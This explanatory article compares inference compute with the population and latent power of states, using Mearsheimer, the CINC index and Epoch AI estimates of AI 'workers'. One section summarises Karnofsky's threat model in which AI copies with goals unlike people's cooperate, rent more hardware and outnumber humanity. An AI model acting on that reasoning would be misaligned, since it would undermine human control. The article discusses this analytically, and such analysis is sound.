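# Inference compute as the population and latent power of AI agents

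## What latent power is, and what inference compute is

Inference compute is the computing capacity that runs trained artificial intelligence (AI) models. Latent power, a term from international relations, means the resources, chiefly population and wealth, that a state can use to build armed forces. Some writers on AI now connect the two. A trained model can run in many copies at once, up to a limit set by the hardware. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If each copy works as an agent, a stock of chips resembles a population, and whoever controls a large stock may hold something like the latent power of a populous state.

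The comparison is useful only if it helps predict who prevails. Political scientists have counted people, steel and soldiers for decades to compare states, with mixed success at distinguishing winners from losers. An index that counted chips would have to be judged by the same standard, whether it compared AI agents or the states that use them.

### Latent power and military power

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, John Mearsheimer (2001) divides a state's power into military power and latent power. Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning he thinks states compete for power because no government above them protects them. A state's military power is the forces it has now, mainly its army and the air and naval forces that support it. Its latent power is what it could draw on to build such forces. Mearsheimer considers the balance of power among states to be largely a balance of military power,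 but governments also watch latent power closely because it shows how powerful a rival may become. China worried American leaders around 2000, when its military was still weak, because it had more than 1.2 billion people and a fast-growing economy.

Great powers need large populations to raise big armies. Israel, with 6 million people at the time Mearsheimer wrote, and Sweden, with 8.9 million, were too small to rank with Russia, the United States or China. Great powers also need wealth to equip, train and constantly modernize their armies, and to pay for great wars. The United States spent about $306 billion fighting the Axis powers between 1941 and 1945, roughly three times its 1940 gross national product (GNP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year).

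Mearsheimer treats both population and wealth as ingredients of latent power, but he measures it by wealth alone. He reasons that a state needs a large population to produce great wealth, so a measure of wealth already captures population. A large population does not guarantee great wealth, however. During the Cold War, China and India had far more people than either superpower but were much poorer.

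A state's total wealth can be a misleading measure of its latent power, which depends on "mobilizable wealth", the part the state can actually spend on defense, and on its level of technology. Britain and Russia had similar GNPs for most of the century before 1914, but much of Russia's output was food that peasants grew and ate themselves. Russian industry could not equip the army in the First World War. Between 1914 and 1917, Russia produced 28,000 machine guns and Germany produced 280,000. For the years 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer therefore uses an index that gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. From 1960 he uses GNP, partly because steel lost its central place in the leading economies around 1970 and partly because the best comparable figures for the two superpowers begin in 1960.

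A rich state may still be militarily weak. It may choose to turn little of its wealth into military power, as Britain did in the nineteenth century. Between 1840 and 1860, Britain held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, yet it never built an army that threatened the continent. Moving an army across the English Channel and fighting on the other side would have been so hard that extra spending would have brought little return. An occupier may also forbid a state from turning its wealth into military power, and Mearsheimer counts Japan under American protection as such a case.

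States differ in efficiency too. By 1942 Germany had overrun much of the Soviet Union's industrial land and appears to have had more than three times as much economic power. The two countries devoted similar shares of national income to the war, yet the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks that year to Germany's 9,200, mainly because it had organized its economy better for mass production. Finally, states can buy different kinds of force. Britain spent much of its defense budget on its navy, which guarded trade and empire but could not conquer France or Germany.

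Military power does not determine who wins a war either. Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with 449,000 front-line troops against Russia's 211,000, but he lost because weather, disease and the Russian strategy of retreat destroyed his army. Mearsheimer accepts that greater resources improve the odds, especially in long wars of attrition, but denies that the balance of power is a highly reliable predictor of victory.

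Other scholars avoid the problem by defining power through results. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Mearsheimer objects that on such a definition nobody can measure power until the contest is over, and that the explanation becomes circular, because the winner's strength is inferred from the victory it is supposed to explain. The objection is sound, but if power means resources, whether compute or any other kind, then we need evidence to tell whether the side with more of them prevails, and it may not.

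### The Composite Index of National Capability

The index that scholars of conflict use most is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to collect data on wars and states, and the current version, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. The index has six components, in three pairs. Two are demographic (how many people a state has, and how many of them live in large cities), two are industrial (its output of iron and steel, and the energy it uses) and two are military (the size of its forces, and what it spends on them). For each component, one divides a state's figure by the total for all states to get its share of the world. The score is the average of the six shares:

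$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Here x_ik is the amount of component k that state i has, and the sum in the denominator runs over every state j. A score of 1 would mean that one state had all the people, industry and soldiers in the world. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for conflict researchers.

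Suppose that the world holds only two states, populous Arden and industrial Brell.

| Component | Arden | Brell | Arden's share | Brell's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 80 million | 20 million | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Urban population | 15 million | 10 million | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Iron and steel (tons) | 10 million | 30 million | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Energy (tons of coal equivalent) | 40 million | 60 million | 0.40 | 0.60 |
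| Military personnel | 600,000 | 200,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Military expenditure | $4 billion | $16 billion | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **CINC (average)** | | | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Brell and Arden score equally on the index. Averaging only their shares of steel and energy, in the spirit of Mearsheimer's measure, gives Brell 0.675 and Arden 0.325, a lead of about two to one. The results differ only because of the weight given to head count, and anyone designing a measure that counts copies of an AI model also has to decide how much weight that count deserves.

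The CINC also mixes the two kinds of power. Four of its components describe latent power, while military personnel and expenditure describe forces that already exist or money already going to them. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains that the index was meant to reflect what scholars agree are the main components of capability, not to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. The project left out political institutions and the competence of leaders because it considered them influences on how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not capabilities themselves. The CINC therefore cannot measure the kind of advantage that let the Soviet Union outproduce Germany.

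### Training, inference and copies

Current AI models are large files of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model, whether to answer a question, write a program or run an agent for several hours. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and every token requires computation.

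The developer pays for training once and can then run the model as often as hardware allows. The research group Epoch AI notes that companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), but running a model takes only a few dozen. Each set of a few dozen GPUs can serve many users or agents at once, so there may be far more agents at work than sets of GPUs. "Copy" here means one running instance with its own task, even if several share the same chips.

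A model's parameters can be loaded onto new chips unchanged, so every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. People can't be copied this way, and each new surgeon has to grow up and go through medical school. Epoch AI concludes that human economies grow more productive only through innovation, whereas AI systems can gain from both innovation and replication.

Epoch AI models a developer's output as proportional to I × T^c, where T is the compute it uses for training, I is the compute it uses for inference, and c measures how much inference compute a given increase in training can save. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. A developer that doubles its chips can double both T and I, which raises its output fourfold if c is 1. This assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and developers can trade training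 for inference only over a limited range. Still, a stock of chips differs from a fixed number of workers because a developer can use the same chips to make the workers better or to run more of them.

### How to count compute

The basic unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A common rule of thumb is that a language model needs about two FLOP for every parameter it uses to read or write one token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion FLOP per token.

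Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second, based on the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

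In theory, one H100 could process about 10,000 tokens a second for the model with 100 billion parameters. Actual output can be far lower, because chips also have to fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, and during inference these steps often take longer than the arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for both steps. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses that index and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so a count in H100e would have missed much of the growth in how many copies could run.

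In a 2026 test that replayed the work of real coding agents, a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system sustained 57.5 agents at once, while the older H200 sustained 1.4, according to results reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That difference is many times larger than the difference in their rated speeds.

The number of copies a machine can run depends on how fast each copy runs. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results from the industry consortium MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Each user received about 161 tokens a second when five requests ran together and about 32 when 1,536 did, but the larger group produced some 60 times as many tokens in total. An operator can thus choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones, which a government cannot do with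 its citizens. Any statement about the size of an AI population therefore needs to specify the model, the hardware and the speed at which the copies run. Given those assumptions, the calculation is simple. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session as one agent and multiplies the number of GPUs by the number of agents each can support.

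### How the two halves fit together

The proposed comparison matches the ingredients of state power with features of AI systems.

| For a state | For AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Running copies of a model | Operators can change the number within minutes |
| Industrial capacity | Chips and the electricity to run them | Equal chip ratings can support unequal numbers of copies |
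| Wealth | The means to buy or rent compute | The user of the chips may not be their owner |
| Armed forces | Agents put to work on a contested task | Most compute serves other purposes |

The first three rows overlap more than their counterparts do among states. In Mearsheimer's account, a large population helps to produce wealth, and it changes slowly. France had 2.5 times Prussia's population in 1830, and a united Germany did not reach 1.7 times France's population until 1913. With AI, wealth produces the population, because money buys the chips and electricity that produce the copies. An index that scored money, chips and copies separately, as the CINC scores its six components, would largely count the same resource three times.

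Renting complicates the third row because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A compute index, meaning any measure that ranks actors by their compute, has to specify whether it counts the compute they own, use or could obtain in a crisis, because the rankings may differ.

The fourth row corresponds to Mearsheimer's gap between latent and military power. A company with a million chips may be using nearly all of them to serve customers or train its next model. The power it could use in a contest depends on how many chips it can divert and how well its software uses them.

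There are two cases, depending on whose power is at stake. In the first, AI agents pursue their own aims against other agents. The comparison with population is then close to literal, since more compute means more agents or faster ones. But agents do not ordinarily own the hardware they run on, and its owner can shut down the whole population at once by cutting the electricity.

The other case is a state that uses AI. The copies are closer to a workforce or an industry than to citizens, and they add to what the state already has. A country with few chips still has its people, territory and army. If one added compute to the CINC as a seventh component of equal weight, a state with all the world's compute would score one seventh of the scale, or about 0.14, higher than an otherwise equal state with none. Someone who thinks compute will decide the contest between states must believe that it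 deserves far more weight than that, or that it will soon drive the other six components. Evidence that a thousand copies outperform ten would not establish either belief, and the record of wars between states cannot show how two groups of AI agents would fare against each other.

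## The view that compute sets the population of AI agents

The view that compute sets the population of AI agents comes down to a division. Take the computing capacity available for running AI, divide it by the capacity that one agent needs, and the result is the number of agents that can work at once:

$$\text{population} = \frac{\text{compute available for inference}}{\text{compute needed per agent}}$$

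An agent's compute needs depend on how many FLOP each token takes and how many tokens the agent produces per second. Suppose a stock of chips delivers 10^18 FLOP/s in practice, the model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and each agent produces 50 tokens per second. Each agent then uses 10^13 FLOP/s, so the chips can support 100,000 agents.

Because new copies need no training, this population can grow as fast as the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold rise in two years, or about 4.1-fold a year. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast slower growth for the leading company's compute, at 3.4-fold a year through 2027, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year and the company's share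 of it 1.5-fold.

The compute each agent needs can also change. If a company's chips quadruple in a year while better software halves that requirement, its population of agents grows eightfold. The strongest version of the view is that compute determines the size of an actor's AI workforce, and that a lead in chips can become a lead in the number of agents within months, whereas a state would need generations to gain a similar lead in human population.

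### From Karnofsky to the "country of geniuses"

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, because they could come to rival people in number. He supposed that training the first such system would take 10^30 FLOP and running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. He adapted both figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain as one guide to the compute that AI would need.

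Dividing the training compute by the compute one copy uses per second gives 10^16 seconds, so the compute that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once.

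Karnofsky treated this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, which might take their number into the billions, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the same chips.

He also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so that no one system could overpower the rest. If AI systems had goals that differed from people's and cooperated with each other, he replied, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." But if the copies serve rival owners instead of cooperating, their worldwide total does not show which owner will win, so an index would have to count each owner's copies separately.

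Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning in 2023 to a model that already existed, OpenAI's GPT-4. Davidson assumed that the hardware that had trained the model could also run it. He took the training run to be 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which gives the average speed of the hardware:

$$\frac{3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{115\times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}\approx 3\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

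The compute per token depends on the number of parameters. OpenAI had not published that number, so Davidson inferred it from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that the best model for a fixed amount of training compute uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with P parameters takes 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², FLOP to train. A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies about 500 billion parameters. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter, so such a model needs about 10^12 FLOP per token.

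The hardware could therefore produce 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 = 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that one human-equivalent copy produces 10 tokens a second, so the hardware could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

That number is probably too high for the hardware he had in mind, because inference usually achieves a smaller share of a chip's rated speed than training does. AI 2027's projections assume developers achieve 40 percent of the rated speed overall, while Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 percent for inference. Those figures would reduce the 300,000 copies to between about 40,000 and 225,000.

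Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. Each generation would then need 100 times the training compute but only 10 times the compute per token. The hardware that trained GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, and the hardware that trained GPT-6 could run 30 million copies of GPT-6. In general, if developers follow the Chinchilla rule and training runs take the same amount of time, the population grows with the square root of training compute.

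Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was more optimistic about the cost of each copy. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted fleets of tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, which would run millions of automated AI researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. Elsewhere in the series he put the total at perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He noted that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than the much weaker GPT-3 had at its release, and concluded that better methods might keep the cost of a token roughly flat even as models improved. If so, the population would grow in direct proportion to the stock of chips, much faster than under Davidson's square root.

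Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the idea familiar with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter." His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a future AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or together, as people do. Amodei based their number on the projected size of chip clusters by about 2027. He based their speed on existing models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but he noted that better chips had roughly offset this so far.

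In January 2026, Amodei extended the comparison with a country in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He asked what a major state's national security adviser should fear from them. This country would take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries could take. At that rate, its 50 million inhabitants would do as much thinking as 500 million people at human speed, even before counting their greater ability. Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* doubled the population to 100 million. It assigned 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, and left the rest for other work.

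Amodei chose these round numbers to illustrate a danger and did not calculate them from a stock of chips. But he takes the comparison literally enough to divide the copies among a state's tasks, as a wartime government might divide its citizens.

### How many workers OpenAI could field

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy with the hardware it had. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity that matches one person's output in a working day on tasks AI can perform. Epoch AI first counted OpenAI's tokens, then converted them into workers.

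Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used about 480,000 of them for inference. After allowing for the low speeds chips achieve in practice, Epoch AI calculated that the inference chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, so each token needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily compute by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

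Epoch AI reached a similar total from usage. ChatGPT probably sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Outside software that calls OpenAI's models might add another 4 trillion, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

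Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is much harder, because it requires deciding how much AI activity matches a given amount of human work. One possibility is to use the speed of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers.

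Another exchange rate comes from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour working day corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Some earlier writers compared hardware directly with the brain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a common but very uncertain assumption, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day matches only about 100,000 brains.

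Epoch AI combined the rates from thinking speed and from timed tasks, using the brain only as a comparison. Its median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, a 750-fold range.

For comparing power, the rate from timed tasks seems the best of these measures, because it is based on work the model finished. Thinking speed counts every token as equally useful, but GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need in thought, and may use many more than a person to fix a program. The brain comparison does not measure work. But METR's tasks come from software, and the rate for legal research or military planning could be very different. The rate also changes with each model, since a model that reasons longer uses more tokens per task, so the same chips amount to fewer workers.

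The choice matters as much in worldwide estimates. The 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assigns each worker 100 tokens a second and estimates that the world's chips could support only 6.8 million workers, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone.

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough test of Davidson's forecast. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day are about 220 million a second, enough for 22 million copies at Davidson's 10 tokens a second per copy. He projected 3 million for GPT-5. The difference came from using less compute per token, not from more hardware. OpenAI's inference chips delivered about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, less than half of the 3 × 10^20 that Davidson's assumptions imply. Those assumptions put GPT-5 at 10^13 FLOP per token, and Epoch AI's estimate is between 17 and 100 times lower. Aschenbrenner's assumption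 that costs per token would stay flat was much closer, and if anything too cautious.

### The same sum for December 2025

Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, about half of it for inference. That half is roughly 870,000 H100e, 1.8 times the earlier 480,000. If each H100e still produced as many tokens a day as before, OpenAI would have produced about 34.5 trillion tokens a day. If each token was also worth as much human work as before, the count of workers would be 1.8 times as high too.

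| Exchange rate | One worker | Workers on the October 2025 estimate | Workers on December 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 144 million |
| Timed software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 4.3 to 43 million |
| Human brain | 10^15 FLOP/s | About 100,000 | About 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's median | | 7 million | About 13 million |

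Constant output per chip is a strong assumption. Newer models may need more or less compute per token, and newer chips may run them more efficiently than their H100e rating suggests. Some of the increase may also come from better information about OpenAI's chips rather than from new chips.

The amount of hardware is much less uncertain than the exchange rate. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's compute in December 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The median count varies only from about 9 to 16 million workers across that range, whereas basing the exchange rate on thinking speed instead of the brain multiplies the count by several hundred.

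The exchange rate matters most when someone compares AI agents with people, as Karnofsky and Amodei do, and it largely cancels out when comparing two owners of AI. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic in December 2025 was 1.19 million H100e. If Anthropic and OpenAI had run equally efficient models and devoted the same share of their chips to inference, OpenAI would have had about 1.5 times as many workers, whether a worker used 240,000 tokens a day or 8 million. A compute index can therefore rank AI populations without an estimate of how many people each one equals. But the ranking depends on the assumption that the models and their efficiency are alike, and it cannot show whether either population outweighs a human army or workforce.

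### Speed against number

A count of workers also doesn't show how fast each copy runs. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 works through the tradeoff between the speed and number of copies for a hypothetical set of 1,000 specialized chips in 2027, with a combined rated speed equal to that of 100,000 H100s. The chips run a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes of memory.

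To produce one token for every copy it serves, a chip has to read the whole model from memory once and each copy's cache separately. The cache is the stored record of the text that the copy has handled so far. If a chip serves 440 copies, it has to read 16 terabytes for each round of tokens, 5 for the model and 11 for the caches. Dean's chip can read 720 terabytes a second, which allows 45 rounds a second. The 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

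Alternatively, the operator can spread the model over ten chips and have them serve ten copies, so the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies in total. Each group of ten chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second and needs to read about 5.3 terabytes per round, so every copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second.

Each copy is now 30 times as fast, but the population is 440 times smaller, so total output has fallen from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. It fell because each read of the model now serves fewer copies.

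Dean expects the leading company to choose a point between these extremes. He projects 300,000 copies for AI research in early 2027, at 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. The forecast's summary gives a higher figure for late 2027, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. These million copies would use 6 percent of the company's compute, with much of the rest going to training, experiments and customers. A company's total compute could therefore run many times more copies than the company uses for any one purpose.

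Epoch AI's method counts output and ignores running speed, so a copy that finishes ten people's work in a day counts as ten workers. This is reasonable for tasks like translation, where a million slow copies can handle a million documents as well as a smaller number of fast ones. Speed matters more in a long proof if each step depends on the one before, because extra copies may have to wait for the next result while a fast copy finishes sooner. It also matters when a defender has an hour to find and repair a fault that an attacker is already exploiting. An index of total output alone would give the same score to populations with very different chances of meeting that deadline.

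### Workers who can do only some jobs

The 7 million workers in Epoch AI's estimate could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people, because METR's exchange rate comes from tasks that the model can complete. If a model fails at a task however many tokens it uses, no number of tokens equals an hour of human work on that task, so the number of equivalent workers can't be calculated. A software engineer may spend the morning fixing programs and the afternoon persuading a client to change a contract. An AI that can only fix programs does not replace the engineer, even if it can fix them for thousands of companies.

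A national population has less of this limitation. People who work in offices can dig trenches, drive trucks or care for the wounded when a war requires it. AI agents can't do this work without machines to control, so a government that adds them to its workforce gains far more in programming or analysis than in the infantry. The count can also understate what AI agents add, because an AI may do things that no person could, and a measure based on human hours leaves out their value.

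The range of tasks AI models can do has widened quickly. Amodei observed in 2026 that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier, but now wrote most of the software at the leading AI developers. As models take on more kinds of work, the same number of human-equivalent workers can do more of what a human population does, so the comparison with people becomes less misleading.

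Even a limited workforce can matter a lot if its owner concentrates it. Seven million AI workers would be a small share of the world's labor force, but far more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at the leading AI companies combined. If the AI workers could do research and their owner assigned them to it, they might find ways to run still more copies, as Karnofsky suggested. On some tasks, the same money also buys far more AI labor than human labor. An hour of debugging by a person might cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. This price advantage is part of what mobilizable wealth would mean for an AI power.

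Milkweed's *Compute as People* found that the AI workforce was small compared with the world's office workers. It used METR's results to estimate that AI models did about 13 hours of human work for $80, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 cost twice that, so half an hour on the chip equaled an hour of expert labor. Nvidia's chips in use at the end of 2024 came to about 4 million H100 equivalents. If all of them had run AI models, they would have done the work of 8 million people, against about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. Even an AI able to do every office task would have added only about 1 percent to that workforce.

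The comparison understates the AI side because chips can run around the clock. In 24 hours, Milkweed's chips would do the work of 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 2.4 percent of the world's knowledge workers. At the same rate, the 15 million H100e the world had by January 2026 could do the work of 90 million people, or 9 percent. These figures still hold only if every chip runs AI models full time and AI can do all of an office worker's job.

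Milkweed expected the share to rise much faster than the stock of chips. The price of a million tokens from a model at GPT-4's level had fallen from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. If the cost of inference kept falling at least tenfold a year, the world would have enough compute to match 10 percent of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But the fall in token prices was measured at a fixed level of ability. If developers spend the savings on better models that use more compute for each task, the number of AI workers will rise more slowly than the price of a token falls.

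## The view that inference compute is a new base of state power

A government with millions of AI workers might design weapons sooner than its rivals, plan operations better and grow its economy faster. Some analysts therefore want to rank states by how much compute they have for running AI.

The most developed version of this idea comes from four OpenAI employees. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether computing will become a decisive resource for national power, and how far a country's inference compute will shape its economic growth and military advantage. OpenAI sells the use of its models and would profit if governments came to see compute as essential to national power. Despite that interest, Pruet and colleagues treat the importance of compute as an open question. They interviewed former officials and scientists, including the former US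 national security adviser H. R. McMaster.

They estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs devoted to AI, enough to write several times as much text in a day as all the books in history. But they accepted in February 2026 that this output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because people had not found the right ways to use them.

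### What a tenfold lead might be worth

Pruet and colleagues reduce the problem to whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The real gap between the United States and China is not far from that. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

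Their example of what faster science could do is submarine detection. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and these can deter an attack only while they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. Before the last submarine first deployed, sensing would be 50 years ahead of the level planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

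However, ten times the compute may not bring ten times the discoveries. If discoveries rise with compute raised to some power *a*, a tenfold lead in compute produces 10 times as many discoveries when *a* is 1, about 3.2 times as many when *a* is 0.5, and about 1.6 times as many when *a* is 0.2. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. The opinions they cite range from Microsoft's aim of compressing 250 years of chemistry into 25 to the worry that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that scientists keep using those theories.

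A lead in compute can also be measured as a lead in time. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, notes that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability about every eight months. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could then match the leader's present model after

$$8\times\log_2 10\approx 27\ \text{months}$$

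if its own stock of chips stayed the same. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the weaker country's stock grew that fast too, it would need only about a year. By then the leader would have moved on, so the weaker country would stay behind by a fairly constant interval. Whether a year is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it.

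It also depends on how much compute the important abilities require. If they require far more than anyone has yet used, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries would risk becoming militarily irrelevant. If they require very little, small groups could reach them too, and a tenfold lead in compute would offer no protection. They also warn that a country could spend heavily on the wrong kind of AI and fall behind rivals that spent their money better.

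### Measuring output and readiness

Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that governments could track, but do not calculate either for any country. One, National Inference Compute, would be the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. Unlike a count of chips, it accounts for how well the chips run and how good the model is.

The United States could deliver roughly 240 trillion tokens a day at the quality of GPT-5, and China roughly 34 trillion. This estimate starts from Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million H100e for the world's AI compute, and assumes that the United States has 72 percent of it and China 10 percent. It also assumes that each country uses half of its share for inference, and that each chip produces tokens at the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. Like the comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, the estimate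 therefore assumes equal efficiency, which a proper measurement would have to check. The measurement would also need a fixed standard of quality, and a country whose models all fell below it would score zero, however many chips it had.

Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. A country with a great deal of compute scattered among private companies may still be slow to use it in an emergency. An adversary with less compute might have already connected it to its armed forces and intelligence agencies.

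Suppose one country can use 10 million H100e in a crisis but needs 30 days to make them available, while its rival can use 3 million after two days. Once both are running, the first country has done 10(*t* − 30) million chip-days of work by day *t*, and its rival has done 3(*t* − 2) million. The totals are equal on day 42. The rival would therefore get more AI work done in a crisis shorter than six weeks, despite having less than a third of the compute, but it would fall far behind in a long war.

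Together, the two measures add speed of mobilization to Mearsheimer's distinction between latent and military power. The CINC has no component for that speed, and an index meant to predict the outcome of short crises would need one.

### When a rival would strike first

A state that sees its rival pulling ahead may be tempted to attack before the lead becomes overwhelming. Pruet and colleagues think the temptation depends on how AI improves as resources grow, and they describe two limiting cases. In the first, capabilities improve gradually, as people who regard AI as a normal technology expect. In the second, they jump abruptly, so that reaching some threshold even slightly before a rival could give a state a decisive advantage.

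They then imagine two states, one of which is permanently behind and must choose between waiting and attacking the other's AI capability. A simple condition captures the choice. Let *p* be the probability, in the weaker state's view, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and *L* the loss it would then suffer. Let *q* be the probability that an attack would prevent this, and *c* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when

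$$q\,p\,L>c$$

Suppose a weaker state would lose 20 by attacking, and the attack has an even chance of working. If AI brings gradual gains and the state would lose only 10 by falling behind, it should never attack, even if it is certain to fall behind. If the gains are abrupt and it would lose 100, it should attack once it thinks the probability of a decisive advantage is above 40 percent. Retaliation by a nuclear-armed leader might do more damage than any loss from waiting, in which case the weaker state has no reason to strike even if the gains are abrupt.

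Pruet and colleagues argue that a weaker state is less likely to attack if it thinks it has time to respond, while uncertainty about an imminent breakthrough makes preventive war more attractive. A published compute index could therefore give the weaker state more reason to act early if governments took a widening gap in compute as a sign of coming dominance. This could happen even if the index were a poor guide to who would win.

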